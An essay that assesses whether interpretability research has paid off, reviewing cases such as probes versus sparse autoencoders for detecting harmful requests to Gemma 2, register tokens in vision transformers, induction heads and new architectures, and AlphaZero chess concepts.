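In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler tool at detecting when a user of the language model Gemma 2 was asking for something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others that came from different sources and included new jailbreaks. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

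The simple tool was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored above 0.999 on the new examples. Detectors based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors based on about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new examples.

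The researchers had expected the opposite, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should have been less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. One reason for the failure was that the autoencoder discarded relevant information. When the researchers trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score on the new examples fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

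The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their training data. Its features showed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have done well by looking for question marks. The team cleaned the data before the comparison, which helped the probe too, and they doubt they would have noticed the fault from probes alone. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect such faults about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers recall that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they looked hard for a good alternative.

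Hendrycks and Hiscott call the probe that outperformed sparse autoencoders "a simple baseline" without mentioning that it reads activations. The result counts against sparse autoencoders but supports the study of internals in general, because a probe that needs little compute worked almost perfectly. It doesn't count against Hendrycks and Hiscott's own approach, representation engineering, which uses directions of much the same kind. However, the probe doesn't explain how Gemma recognises a harmful request.

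The *Pragmatic Vision* post, by the same team, gives autoencoders a narrower role. Autoencoders are good at finding things researchers weren't looking for, such as a representation of whether a model can recall facts about a given person. When researchers already know what they are looking for, collecting examples of it works better.

### Smaller filters for image classifiers

The oldest item on Potts's list is Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They studied the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The network moved filters 11 pixels wide across a photograph in steps of 4 pixels. To see what a unit responded to, they kept its activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse to produce an image.

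The images showed Zeiler and Fergus two faults in the network. The filters in the first layer picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer contained false patterns like those that appear when samples are too far apart, as when a wheel in a film seems to turn backwards. They therefore reduced the first-layer filters to 7 pixels wide and the steps between filter positions to 2 pixels. The right label was then missing from the network's five best guesses for 16.5 per cent of photographs, down from 18.1 per cent.

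Here the internal finding came first and led to the change. It is less certain how much the finding contributed, because the new network also had more connections in its middle layers. Trying different filter sizes might have led to the same design. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the error further, to 16.0 per cent, by enlarging some layers, but they give no reason based on the images for doing so.

Guided Backpropagation, which failed the test with random weights, descends from Zeiler and Fergus's method. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis that found both methods partly just recover the input. That didn't matter much to Zeiler and Fergus, because they could check their diagnosis by building the new network and measuring its error.

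### From induction heads to new architectures

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, an induction head retrieves what followed the first "Marie" and makes "Curie" more likely. The paper argues that these heads play a major part in language models' ability to pick up patterns from a prompt. Later evidence supports this for simple patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. Performance fell to chance in the two smaller models and dropped sharply in the largest, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

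Potts says that this discovery led to better state space models. These models update a fixed-size summary as they read a text, so they need less computation on long texts than a transformer, which compares every word with all the earlier ones. But they were worse than transformers at modelling language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

Researchers borrowed a test from the work on induction heads, in which a model has to recall what came after a special symbol earlier in a sequence. A small attention model got every answer right, while two existing state space models scored 35.6 and 6.8 per cent. Guessing would have scored 5 per cent. The researchers then designed a new layer, H3, which scored 100 per cent. One part of it keeps the most recent symbols, and another can store a symbol for the rest of the sequence. The layer can check whether the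 current symbol matches an earlier one by multiplying signals together.

They also measured perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A transformer of similar size scored 20.6.

| Type of layer | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
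| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap between the older design and the transformer. But both versions that beat the transformer included two attention layers, and with those layers H3's lead over the older design shrank from 3.0 to 0.2.

The work on induction heads influenced the design by suggesting which ability to test. But the test requires only a model's outputs, and Fu and colleagues also drew on earlier research into forms of attention that need less computation. The work on induction heads is even less closely linked to BASED, the other architecture Potts mentions. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) presents BASED as the result of experiments and theory on how much a model can recall with a given amount of memory.

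### Register tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a set of activations called a token. DINOv2, an otherwise excellent vision transformer, worked badly with a program that finds objects in photographs. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to about 2 per cent of the tokens, whose activations were far larger than those of the rest. These outliers mostly belonged to plain patches of background.

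Darcet and colleagues used probes to find out what the outliers contained. An outlier held less information than an ordinary token about where its patch was in the image, but far more about the image as a whole. Given one token from a picture of an aircraft, a probe named the type of aircraft correctly 79.1 per cent of the time if the token was an outlier and 17.1 per cent if it was not. The researchers guessed that the network was using the tokens of uninformative patches to hold intermediate results. They gave it blank tokens, called registers, to use instead, and trained it again.

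The outliers disappeared. On a standard set of photographs, the object-finding score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for another model, but fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, for a third. Gains on other tasks were small. DINOv2's accuracy at classifying photographs, for instance, rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent.

This is the best case on Potts's list, because the researchers diagnosed the fault from activations, predicted a remedy and compared networks trained with and without it. Others had proposed the remedy for translation in 2020, but these researchers discovered why vision transformers needed it. The remedy is still in use. *ViT-5* (2026) describes a family of vision transformers that all include four registers. The explanation has needed some revision. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that a single token can reproduce most of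 the effect of four trained registers, and suggests that their main role may be simply to hold large activations.

Potts also says that causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal steps to those of a simpler algorithm, has improved the steering of language models. But this example won't persuade anyone who doubts that people need to steer models through their internals.

### What people have learned about chess and biology

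Studying internals has also turned up things about networks that researchers didn't expect. Amodei mentions that language models plan ahead for rhymes. When Anthropic's researchers traced a model writing a couplet, they found that features for possible rhyming words were active before it began the second line, and that suppressing one of them changed how the line ended. This was surprising because the model produces one word at a time. A person who thinks science should explain networks can count this finding as a success even if it never improves a network.

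Networks might also have learned things about the world that people don't know. In the AlphaZero study that Ségerie cited, researchers looked only for known chess concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new ones in work published in 2025. They searched for directions that separated AlphaZero's activations for its preferred continuation from those for worse continuations. They kept a direction only if another network could learn the corresponding concept from examples and the concept seemed to be missing from human games.

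Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four improved, which is encouraging, but four players are very few and there was no comparison group. The internals were used only to choose the lessons, and the grandmasters saw moves, not activations. Researchers could test whether the internals helped by giving a second group of players the same number of AlphaZero's moves, chosen without looking inside the network.

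In biology, many findings so far are rediscoveries. In 2025 the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all kinds of organisms, reported features that matched the remains of viruses in bacterial DNA and the boundaries of coding regions within genes. Biologists already knew about both, so the matches are evidence that the features are real, but they don't add to biological knowledge. Elana Simon and James Zou went slightly further with a protein model, finding features that responded to proteins whose database entries seemed to be missing a label.

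A medical example from January 2026 is closer to a discovery. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, and its partner Prima Mente examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They reported that the model relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, and that a simple classifier based on length also worked on a separate group of patients. If other laboratories confirm this, doctors could have a new test whose basis they understand. The initial support for these three biological findings came from existing databases or patient data, not from new laboratory experiments by an independent team. The test on a separate group of patients is the strongest of these checks, because a pattern peculiar to the original patients would probably have failed there.

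### What counts as a fair trial

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that more than a decade of work is long enough to judge the field. Amodei also dates the field to about 2014, but says that researchers studied mainly image networks until 2020. His company began studying language models in 2021. Sparse autoencoders attracted wide attention only in October 2023, and Google DeepMind's team gave them lower priority 17 months later. Those 17 months are long enough to conclude that one tool is disappointing, but not to rule out a better one. Neural networks also had a poor record for much of the half-century before 2012.

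Funding has also been modest. Hendrycks and Hiscott speak of "millions of dollars" for numerous projects, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million. A field with a small budget can produce less than engineering does and still be worth the money.

Engineering has produced more than the study of internals. Zeiler and Fergus's visualisations led to a gain of at most 1.6 percentage points on ImageNet, while the error of the winning entries fell from about 16 per cent to under 4 between 2012 and 2015. Much of the last improvement came from residual connections, which let information skip past a layer. Their inventors had noticed that adding layers to a network could make it worse even on its training examples, which they could see without interpreting any units. Developers later built the transformer and today's language models without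 first finding circuits in earlier networks.

Potts replies that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. By this broad definition of interpretability, the residual connections belong on his list too. But the definition also means that interpretability can hardly fail, because nobody improves a network without studying it in some way. Hendrycks and Hiscott make it too easy for the field to fail, because they count it against the field that a probe outperformed sparse autoencoders but don't credit the field for the probe.

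How long to wait for results depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a science of networks can be as patient as physicists are, but someone who expects dangerous AI within five years has to judge the tools that exist now. Among these, probes that take little compute look considerably better than complete explanations.

A fairer test than either list would start with a random sample of interpretability papers from a single year. Five years later, researchers could check how many of the findings other teams had reproduced, and how many had helped somebody build, repair or understand something. They should do the same for a sample of engineering papers, because most proposals for improving networks also fail, and people remember the ones that worked.
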